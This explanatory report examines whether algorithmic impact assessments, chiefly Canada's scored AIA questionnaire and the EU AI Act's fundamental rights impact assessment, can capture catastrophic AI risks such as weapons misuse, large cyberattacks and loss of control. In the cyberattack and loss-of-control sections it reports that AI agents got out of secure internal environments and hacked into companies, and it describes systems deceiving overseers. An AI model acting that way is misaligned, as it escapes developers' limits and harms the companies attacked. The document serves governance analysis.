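# Algorithmic impact assessments and low-probability catastrophic AI risks

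## What an algorithmic impact assessment is, and which AI risks count as catastrophic

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of how an automated system is likely to affect people. The organisation that plans to use the system usually carries out the review itself before deploying it, and updates the review afterwards. Canada requires an AIA for automated decisions by federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a related assessment focused on fundamental rights.

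Suppose a benefits office buys a tool that reads claims, summarises the evidence and drafts a decision for a caseworker. A software firm built the tool on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can perform many different tasks and that other firms build into their own products. The official who fills in the assessment can write that the tool may misread medical evidence or treat some groups of claimants worse than others. She also believes there is a small chance that the underlying model will one day contribute to mass harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Can she record that risk on the form, and would doing so help?

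### Where the assessments come from

Algorithmic impact assessments descend from environmental law. Since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, American federal agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement before "major actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) quotes that phrase and proposes the statements as a model for documenting AI. Privacy and data protection assessments applied the same practice to personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to assess any processing "likely to result in a high risk to the rights and freedoms" of people, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Automated decision-making and data about vulnerable people both trigger this duty, so a European benefits office would almost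 certainly have to carry out an assessment already.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (AI Now Institute, 2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues adapted these models for public agencies that use automated decision systems. They objected that data protection assessments are not public and have no built-in review by outside researchers. In their version, an agency discloses each system before committing to use it, assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and plans how outside researchers will get access. The public can then comment, and can challenge a deficient assessment before an oversight body or in court. The agency repeats the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years. The idea then spread to governments and companies. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes Canada's version as a checklist.

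Most algorithmic impact assessments follow similar steps. The organisation describes the system and its purpose, identifies the people it will affect, sets out the likely impacts on them, and explains how it will reduce the harmful ones. A responsible official signs off the assessment. The organisation publishes it if the rules require it to, and reviews it when the system changes. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) identifies ten components common to all existing types of impact assessment. They include a source of legitimacy, a forum to which the assessor answers, and redress for people who suffer harm, which are easy to miss in a list of steps.

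An algorithmic impact assessment depends heavily on what counts as an impact. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues treat impacts as objects that people construct for evaluation, and urge assessors to keep them as close as possible to actual harms. For example, a family that goes without money because of a wrong refusal has suffered a harm, while the rate of wrong refusals by age group is an impact devised for an office to measure. A catastrophe that has never happened has caused no actual harm, so assessors would have to construct its impact from scenarios.

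Impact assessments have added new categories of harm before. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) recounts how environmental justice entered environmental assessments. Developers had long sited harmful projects in degraded places where disadvantaged communities lived. Public concern about environmental racism grew, people brought lawsuits, and an executive order then directed agencies to consider the issue. So a harm missing from today's forms may still belong there. The precedent is imperfect for catastrophic AI risk, though, because those communities were already living with the damage and could go to court over it.

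AI impact assessments have mostly focused on rights. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl et al., 2023) analysed 38 of them and found that human rights came up most often, with bias, fairness and data protection also common. It cited only seven documents with a dedicated discussion of safety, meaning harm to humans from AI systems, and found just one that separated short-, medium- and long-term risks. The database searches ended in early 2021, before general-purpose models came into wide use, so the review is better evidence of early assessments than of current ones.

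### Probability, severity and expected harm

Some of the trouble arises because "risk" has several meanings. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates four common uses: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. An official required to "list the risks" of a tool could reasonably answer "wrong refusals", "poor testing", "2%" or a sum of money.

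Expected harm is the probability of a hazard times its severity, which is the harm it would cause if it happened. In an invented example, a software fault that stops emergency payments has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a year and would cause ten deaths, while a catastrophe involving the underlying model has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance over the same year and would cause a million deaths. Both have an expected harm of one death a year (0.1 × 10 for the fault and 0.000001 × 1,000,000 for the catastrophe). The catastrophe is a tail risk, an outcome with low probability and very large harm.

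The two risks look alike in this calculation, but the office knows far more about the payment fault. If 20 of the 200 offices that ran similar software last year had the fault, 1 in 10 is a sensible estimate of its probability. That figure is a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. Nobody has a base rate for the catastrophe. If its true probability were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be ten deaths a year instead of one, and the office couldn't detect the mistake from its records.

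### Who assesses what

The benefits office is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The company that trained the model is a developer, known in EU law as a provider. The software firm between them is also a developer by the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* glossary, which covers any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

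A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model together with what surrounds it: the interface, the claims database, and the permissions to act. Reisman and colleagues would also include the caseworkers who interpret the output and the history of discrimination in the setting. But they warned against a definition so broad that an agency would have to assess the spell-checker in its word processor.

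An AIA is therefore usually about one system in one setting, and Stahl and colleagues found that the documents they reviewed make the organisation using the AI responsible for it. This arrangement suits wrong refusals, which depend heavily on how the office works. It handles hazards of the model itself rather poorly, because thousands of deployers may use the same model, and each would have to assess the same hazard with little information about how the developer trained or tested it.

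An assessment can also consider how much the office's own decision changes the risk. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which deploying or releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a stranger could misuse the model to plan an attack whether or not the benefits office buys its tool, the purchase adds almost no marginal risk, however large the total risk may be.

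### The main pathways to catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death, or of damage on a comparable scale, although laws set the threshold at different points. The AI Act's term, systemic risk, is broader. It covers large-scale risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the examples in the Act's recitals, which include weapons development and self-replicating models alongside discrimination and disinformation. Researchers also group catastrophic risks with other risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them in two taxonomies, one by cause and one by area of harm. The taxonomy of harms has unfair discrimination in one part and weapons, cyberattacks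 and mass harm in another. A list can include a risk without estimating its likelihood, but an assessment that leads to a decision can hardly avoid considering how likely the risk is.

There is little scientific evidence on how likely catastrophic AI harm is. When a United Nations scientific panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). That statement includes no probability. The evidence is easier to judge one pathway to harm at a time.

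**Biological and chemical weapons.** A model could give a malicious person expertise that they would otherwise lack. There is good evidence that models have relevant knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. The effect on the chance of an attack is much less clear. Early trials that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found little or no effect, while a later one found that AI helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks. An attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Legal limits and secrecy keep researchers from testing the whole sequence, so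 the evidence on how often anyone could turn a model's knowledge into a weapon is poor.

**Large cyberattacks.** Bengio and colleagues report strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, and describe an intrusion in which, by the developer's account, the attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort. Their evidence ends in December 2025, when nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, and events in 2026 have made it out of date. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. By then, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the American government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two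 new models because of their cyber capabilities, and had asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview of another. Breaking into a company is still far from mass harm. A catastrophic attack would disable something like a power grid for long enough to kill large numbers of people.

In **loss-of-control** scenarios, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only through extreme effort or loss, or not at all. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system that can undermine control, for example by deceiving its overseers and carrying out long plans, that has a propensity to do so, and that people deploy where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about these scenarios. Some consider them implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. Writing on the evidence of 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems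 lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. The break-ins of 2026 make that reassurance look dated because agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, which is part of the scenario, although people were not shown to be permanently unable to stop them.

The condition about deployment matters for the benefits office. Bengio and colleagues break it down into how critical the surrounding processes are, what resources the system can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. The developer may know little about these, but the office knows, or could find out, whether its tool only drafts letters or can also release payments, run code and reach other government networks. The official can say almost nothing useful about whether the model would help someone make a weapon, but she may be the best-placed person to describe what it could do from inside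 her department.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control all suggest a single terrible event. Kasirzadeh contrasts this "decisive" picture with an "accumulative" one. She writes about existential risk, which is narrower than catastrophic risk because it covers only human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes one of these outcomes. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens economic, political and military systems until a shock that a more resilient society would have absorbed triggers a collapse.

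Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. None of these needs to be catastrophic alone, because they interact. For example, as governments step up surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which further weakens democratic institutions. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, where contributions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem. The scenario shows that the pathway is coherent, but she attaches no probability to it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and also concluded that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative rather than sudden, but they aimed to describe the literature and did not test whether its claims were plausible.

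Gradual catastrophe poses a different problem for impact assessment. Assessors already know the kinds of harm that contribute to it. The benefits official may accurately record that her tool intrudes on privacy or weakens claimants' trust in the state, but she can't see the combined effect of such harms across every other office and company. Each assessment could honestly report a tolerable impact, with nobody responsible for adding them up. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* describes the same difficulty in environmental assessment, where agencies documented effects incrementally, so policymakers could evaluate them only piecemeal.

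### Four views

People who have considered the official's problem take roughly four positions. Some hold that AIAs exclude catastrophic risks by design, because the assessments concern one system's effects on identifiable people. Others would extend AIAs with questions about severe misuse, dangerous access and loss of control. Many would leave the matter to developers, who can test a model before anyone builds a product on it. And some want to keep catastrophic risk out of AIAs altogether, because they fear that speculation about disasters will draw attention away from the claimants whom automated decisions are harming now. These positions overlap more than the disputes between their defenders suggest. Someone can believe that the official's form cannot cover mass harm, be glad of it, and still want the developer to answer for that harm somewhere else.

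## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated decisions

If the official worked for a Canadian federal department, she would fill in an online questionnaire with scored answers. The total score places a project at one of four impact levels, which determines how much scrutiny the project gets before it affects claimants. The questionnaire supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a set of rules from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal administration. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the rules took effect in April 2019 and cover systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020.

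### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning decisions that officials make under legal powers and that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists examples such as assessing a benefit application, deciding whether someone may enter Canada and authorising the sale of a drug. A system is covered even if it only gives an officer a score or a summary, so the benefits office could not avoid the questionnaire by leaving the final decision to a caseworker. Any system that replaces or assists human judgement counts, whether or not it uses AI, but a program that only applies an age limit from a regulation does not.

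The duty applies to systems in production, meaning those in use and affecting real clients. A small pilot counts if its outputs contribute to real decisions. Research projects and systems in test environments are exempt, because the Secretariat doesn't want to burden researchers or discourage experiments. This exemption is sensible for ordinary harms, since a tool running on sample data doesn't deny anyone a benefit. It suits harms like the break-ins of 2026 less well, because the AI agents responsible had no clients. A department experimenting with such agents would still have to follow federal security and privacy rules, but it would not have to complete an AIA.

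About 97 federal institutions have to comply with the directive. It covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces or the Canada Revenue Agency. National security systems are also exempt, though the Secretariat encourages departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they can. Some of the federal systems with the most obvious potential for severe harm may therefore never go through the questionnaire.

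### What each impact level requires

The Secretariat circulated new wording for the directive in November 2024, as part of its fourth review of the rules. In that draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program must complete, approve and publish the AIA before the system goes into production. The deputy head, who runs the department, can name another senior official to do this instead. The final directive numbers some clauses differently, so its wording may also depart from the draft in places. The draft attaches these main requirements to the four levels:

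| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one outside expert | At least one outside expert | At least two outside experts |
| Human role | The system can decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | The system can decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
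| Explanation | A general account of how the system works | Specific reasons for each refusal as well | Specific reasons for each refusal as well | Specific reasons for each refusal as well |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The approvals at the two lower levels were new. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level I or II system needed no approval to operate, and a department did not have to notify clients about a Level I system. The 2023 version also let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert, but the draft removed that option.

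The draft also widened the experts' job. They review the AIA and its supporting documents along with the system, so an outsider could object that an office had scored a question too low. But an office consults these experts only if its own answers put the project at Level II or above. If the office underestimates the risks badly enough to score the project at Level I, it loses the reviewer most likely to notice. At Level I, an official's concern about the model underneath her tool may reach only her own department and whoever reads the published form, while a Level IV project goes to ministers.

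### How the points add up

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Answers to the risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. A separate mitigation score runs up to 77.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automation, clients, legal authority |
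| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, accountability |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Explainability, continued learning, protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Type of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, dignity, health, economic interests, environment |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, bias |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Who was consulted, and what concerns they raised |
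| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

A project is at Level I if it scores up to 25% of the maximum, Level II if it scores 26% to 50%, Level III if it scores 51% to 75%, and Level IV if it scores 76% or more. The level therefore changes at roughly 43, 85 and 127 points, though the exact cut-offs depend on how the tool rounds percentages.

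The data questions carry slightly more points than the impact questions. A project that scored every impact point but none in the other areas would reach only 31%, or Level II. The 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a similar balance, with 44 of its 126 risk points for data and 42 for impact. Its single question about the system carried no points, while that area now has 17.

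These weights express policy judgements. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) draws on an interview with two officials who oversee the tool. It reports that the Secretariat sets a question's points by judging how important it is relative to the others. Using personal data adds points, for example. The officials described no calculation that ties a point to a quantity of expected harm, so a project that scores 60% is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30%. The scores are better understood as a way to sort projects into four levels of scrutiny.

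The impact questions do not include probability either. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the office must rate the impacts a decision "could have" on people's health and well-being, from little or none to very high. It also rates impacts on rights, dignity and privacy, economic interests and the environment, and answers questions about how long the impacts last and whether they are reversible. "Could" seems broad enough to include a remote possibility. But the draft directive defines the levels by what a decision will "likely" do, so a Level IV decision is one that will likely have very high impacts. An official considering a one-in-a-million disaster could therefore justify "very high" from the wording of the question and "little to no impact" from the wording of the directive.

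### The mitigation deduction

The current score, which sets the level, is the same as the raw score unless the office earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, in which case it is 15% lower. There are 77 points available, and 80% of 77 is 61.6, so an office needs at least 62 to qualify for the reduction.

Suppose the benefits tool has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays at that level, so a human must make the final decision on each claim and the deputy head must approve the system. With 62 points the score falls to 76.5 (90 × 0.85), or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II. It could then decide claims without direct human involvement, and the assistant deputy minister could approve it. Earning any of the remaining 15 mitigation points would have no further effect.

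The deduction doesn't always lower the level. A raw score of 110 falls from 65% to 55% and stays at Level III, and the maximum raw score of 169 falls to 85% and stays at Level IV. But a project with a raw score of 149, or 88%, would drop just below Level IV and no longer need the Treasury Board's approval.

The 15% deduction applies to the whole raw score, regardless of which risks the measures address. Most of the mitigation questions in the 2025 wording concern bias testing, audit trails, appeals and the handling of personal information. A few, such as those on built-in security and closed networks, relate to misuse or to an agent that exceeds its permissions. An office could therefore qualify for the deduction mainly through good record-keeping and privacy practices, and the deduction would also reduce the points it received because criminals might exploit the system. It could score nothing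 for consultation and still qualify if it lost no more than five of the 67 points for other measures.

According to notes that the Government of Canada publishes with the tool's source code, each answer's stored value includes its weight. In the notes' example, "Yes" has the value "item1-3" and adds three points, while "No" has the value "item2-0" and adds none. The software adds up the risk and mitigation weights separately, then combines the two scores to produce the result.

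The tool applies the deduction when it calculates a project's impact level. The department must then carry out the measures that the directive requires at that level, but according to the tool's page, doing so does not change the level. Only a new AIA with updated information can lower it.

The distinction is less firm in practice, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a second AIA before production, and some of the measures the directive requires also appear among the mitigation questions. From Level II upwards, for example, a department must carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for examining how a project affects different groups. One mitigation question is whether the department has done this analysis for its data. A department near the 80% threshold could carry out the analysis because its first level required it, report it in the second AIA,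 and end up at a lower level.

### When the answer is unknown

The Secretariat instructs offices to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an office gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On a risk question, however, the office ends up treating an unknown danger as the smallest one on the list.

The 2025 wording softens this for a few questions. An office can answer "unsure" when it doesn't know whether its training data represent its clients or contain biases that could lead to discrimination, but it must explain why. It can also mark the proportion of clients affected as unknown. The questions about health, rights and economic interests have no such option, so an official who doesn't know how badly a decision could affect people's health would follow the instruction and answer "little to no impact".

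This gives offices little incentive to investigate. For example, two offices might buy the same tool. One hires a security team, learns that fraudsters could manipulate the tool, and answers "yes" to the question about heightened risk from malicious actors. The other never checks and follows the instruction for unknown answers. The first office would probably score higher, although the danger is the same.

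Still, the rule has a reasonable justification. An office completes its first AIA at the beginning of the design phase, when it may not have chosen its data or supplier. If every unknown counted as the worst possible answer, many harmless projects might start at Level III or IV. The second AIA and the scheduled reviews after it let the office replace its guesses with facts, and the Secretariat recommends more frequent reviews for systems at the two highest levels. These updates help with facts the office can find out, such as the security classification of its data. But the office will probably know no more at the second AIA than at the first about how likely a general-purpose model is to contribute to mass harm, so under the rule this concern would never add a point.

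Each impact rating comes with a text box where the office explains its choice and describes potential risks and mitigations. The official could still mention weapons or loss of control there, and the department would publish what she wrote. But the text doesn't affect the score, so it cannot by itself trigger peer review or higher-level approval.

### General-purpose and generative tools

Under the scope guide, whether generative AI is in scope depends on how it is used, as with any other technology. A tool that summarises a client's information so that an officer can determine eligibility is in scope, as is a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers. A chatbot that directs people to government websites is out of scope, as is a tool that summarises an unclassified news article for a team. Research, brainstorming and drafting documents are also out of scope, as long as they don't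 affect anyone's rights, privileges or interests.

The benefits office's tool is clearly in scope, since it summarises evidence and drafts decisions. The same department would not need an AIA to use the same model for writing software or drafting policy papers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests voluntary compliance for some systems outside the scope, such as those that support policy decisions. This scope is awkward for catastrophic risk, because a coding agent with wide access to government networks could have more opportunity to do damage than a tool that only drafts letters to claimants.

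The questionnaire also does little to identify general-purpose models. The office names the outside company that developed the system, describes the model and explains why it chose that model. It also states whether the model is generative, but the Secretariat's examples for that answer are linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes, which are much older statistical methods for classifying data. A large language model and a simple spam classifier could therefore receive the same answer. No question covers what else the model can do or what its developer found when testing it for dangerous capabilities.

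Several questions concern what a system could do from inside the department. The office must state whether the system will interface with other IT systems, whether it operates in a closed network, and whether anyone controls who has access to it. The answers would help someone assess the risk of loss of control, but they are too coarse to settle much. A tool that only reads a claims database and one that can change records and release payments would both be reported as interfacing with other systems.

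The draft directive also requires departments to have a process for testing a system's underlying model before production, but the stated purpose is to find inaccuracy, bias and other problems that could lead to unfair outcomes or infringe human rights. If a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for a specific audit or investigation, and to bring in outside reviewers. A department could presumably use this right to examine a model's dangerous capabilities, but the draft does not require it to.

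In response to the fourth review, AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for scenario planning and for mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group compared the safeguards it wanted for advanced AI with those in nuclear power and aviation. Neither proposal appears in the 2025 wording of the questionnaire.

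### The published assessments

By August 2024 federal agencies had published 22 AIAs, according to Kaye, and nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department. The number has probably grown since then, as Canada's Open Government Portal lists an August 2025 assessment of facial recognition in the passport program. Kaye doesn't break the 22 down by level, and the portal's listings don't include levels, so it is hard to say how many projects have reached Level III or IV.

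The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage work on Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit, give a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and an impact level of 1. If the maximum scores from the 2024 version applied, the raw score was 24% of its maximum and the mitigation score 63%. The mitigation score was too low for the deduction, so the current score stayed at 30. At Level I, the tool needed no peer review, notice to clients or Gender-based Analysis Plus, but about three more raw points would have moved it to Level II.

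Another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a tool that ranks Employment Insurance claims for recalculation, starting with those whose benefit is most likely to change. The tool scored only 27 points but was rated Level II. The office presumably used an older version of the questionnaire with fewer total points, so raw scores from different years are not comparable.

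The record now also includes tools that generate text. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gave Level II, at the design stage, to a prototype AI assistant meant to reduce a backlog of federal pay cases. In March 2026 the department published an AIA for a Compensation Virtual Assistant, which searches approved pay policies and writes summaries for the advisers who handle cases. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes this assistant as having one narrow use, for which the department assessed it.

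All of these assessments depend on how carefully a department examines its own project. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, acknowledged that the quality of the assessments varies. Departments don't have to work with his team on them, and IT staff who knew little about law or human rights often wrote the early ones. Publication can partly make up for these weaknesses when affected people have someone to read the documents for them. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the AIA process, was surprised to find a Gender-based Analysis Plus published with the assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. The analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants.

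## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems, including public agencies, to describe in writing how a system could affect people's fundamental rights, and to send the result to a regulator. This fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) has no total score or impact levels. Nobody has to complete one yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027.

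### Which deployers must carry one out

Whether the duty applies depends on both the system and the organisation using it. Article 27 covers only systems that are high-risk because they have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing claims for public benefits, screening job applicants or examining asylum applications. It does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

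*Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to deployers that are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, or organisations of any kind that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance (Annex III, points 5(b) and 5(c)). One of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A welfare agency is therefore covered, but an ordinary private company that uses high-risk AI to screen job applicants is not.

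A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) contains an exception, often called the filter, for systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only "a preparatory task". The provider makes this judgement itself and registers it in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration but reduced the information the provider has to enter.

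*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, warns that preparatory work can still shape a decision. Its example is a tool that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help establish where they come from. If the tool is wrong and nobody corrects it, the person could lose protection. The supplier of a benefits tool might argue that summarising evidence is only preparation, though this argument is much weaker if the tool also drafts the decision. Canada's directive avoids this dispute because it covers any system that assists an officer's judgement.

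### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 lists six elements. The agency describes (a) the process in which it will use the system, in line with the provider's intended purpose, and (b) how long and how often it will do so. It identifies (c) the people likely to be affected and (d) the risks of harm to them, taking into account the information the provider supplies. It also describes (e) how people will oversee the system and (f) what the agency will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

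The wording of points (c) and (d) matters most for catastrophic risk. Point (c) covers the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" when the agency uses the system in its own setting. Point (d) covers "specific risks of harm likely to have an impact on" those people. So a harm belongs in the assessment if it is specific and likely, and reaches people through the agency's own use of the system.

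It is unclear how strictly to read "likely". If it refers to the chance that the harm will happen, it excludes a one-in-a-million disaster. But it could also refer to who would be affected if the harm did happen, which would leave room for rare harms. The assessment's focus on fundamental rights is less of an obstacle. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to life, so a FRIA can cover deaths, including a large number of them.

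According to the recitals, the Act gives this work to deployers because they know how they will use the system and which vulnerable groups it will affect, so they can notice risks that the developer did not foresee. That is a good reason to ask a welfare agency about its claimants, but not about the biological capabilities of the model its tool is built on.

### Notification and updating

Once the agency has finished the assessment, it notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and submits the completed template. The agency may be exempt from this requirement if it is using the system under an emergency authorisation, such as for public security. Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve the assessment before the agency starts using the system, so a FRIA has no equivalent of the Treasury Board's approval of a Level IV project in Canada.

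Article 27 doesn't require publication either, but another part of the Act requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. Under the amended rules, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority.

The authority that receives the form has limited power over a general-purpose model, because only the Commission supervises such models. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office more responsibility for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but left most deployers under national supervision. If the official wrote that the model could help someone build a weapon, the national authority could investigate the agency's tool but would have to refer the concern about the model to the Commission.

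The duty to assess applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases an agency can rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing assessment. It must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed, which leaves the judgement to the agency. This is a weakness for tools built on general-purpose models, because a developer can replace a model with a much more capable version while the agency's process, claimants and oversight stay the same. The agency may then see nothing to update.

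### The overlap with data protection assessments

A FRIA covers much of what is in the data protection impact assessment that a welfare agency already needs, including the system's purpose, the people affected and the safeguards. It also covers rights that have little to do with personal data, such as the right to an effective remedy.

Article 27 originally required the FRIA to "complement" the data protection assessment. The 2026 amendment allows the agency to refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the FRIA. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, already combines the two assessments in a 64-page document. It starts with a shared description of the project and then checks whether each assessment is necessary.

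Combining the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) with a data protection assessment saves work, but a FRIA that draws on a poor data protection assessment will have the same faults. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, describes existing data protection assessments as often minimal, with no public disclosure or participation. They are also unlikely to cover catastrophic risk, since they start from what an organisation does with personal data.

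### The exemption for critical infrastructure

Article 27 exempts high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III). These are AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A public water company could therefore use AI to help keep drinking water safe without completing a FRIA, even though a failure might hurt far more people than a faulty benefits tool.

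The recitals on Article 27 don't explain the exemption. The most likely reason is that these systems control equipment and rarely make decisions about individuals, so a form about categories of affected people doesn't suit them well. But the exemption excuses the deployers whose systems could perhaps most directly cause mass physical harm from the Act's main impact assessment.

Other duties still apply to these systems. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the provider must also meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The recitals to the 2026 amendment describe these requirements as a response to problems such as unpredictable model behaviour and attacks by third parties. The operator must use the system according to its instructions, assign people to oversee it and monitor how it works.

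The Act also requires serious incidents to be reported, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same starting date for this duty, 2 December 2027. Serious incidents, as the Act defines them, include a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A report made after such a disruption may help other operators, but it cannot replace an assessment made beforehand.

The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger them. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance generally does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition could be difficult to apply to AI agents. For example, a grid operator might give an agent routine office work on a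 network that also connects to control systems. Whether the high-risk rules apply may depend on whether a regulator counts an agent exceeding its permissions as a dangerous malfunction.

### The 2026 amendment and the missing template

The changes come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, dates the Council's decision to 29 June and the regulation to 8 July. It published the text on 24 July, and the law entered into force on 27 July. Legislators postponed the Annex III duties, including the FRIA, by 16 months from 2 August 2026 because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up their authorities.

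Some agencies may have much longer to comply. If a high-risk system was already on the market before the new date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities also have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Under the recitals, the grace period covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A welfare agency that bought an existing tool in 2028 might therefore argue that it had until 2030 to complete its FRIA. It is unclear whether a new version of the tool's underlying general-purpose model would count as a significant design change.

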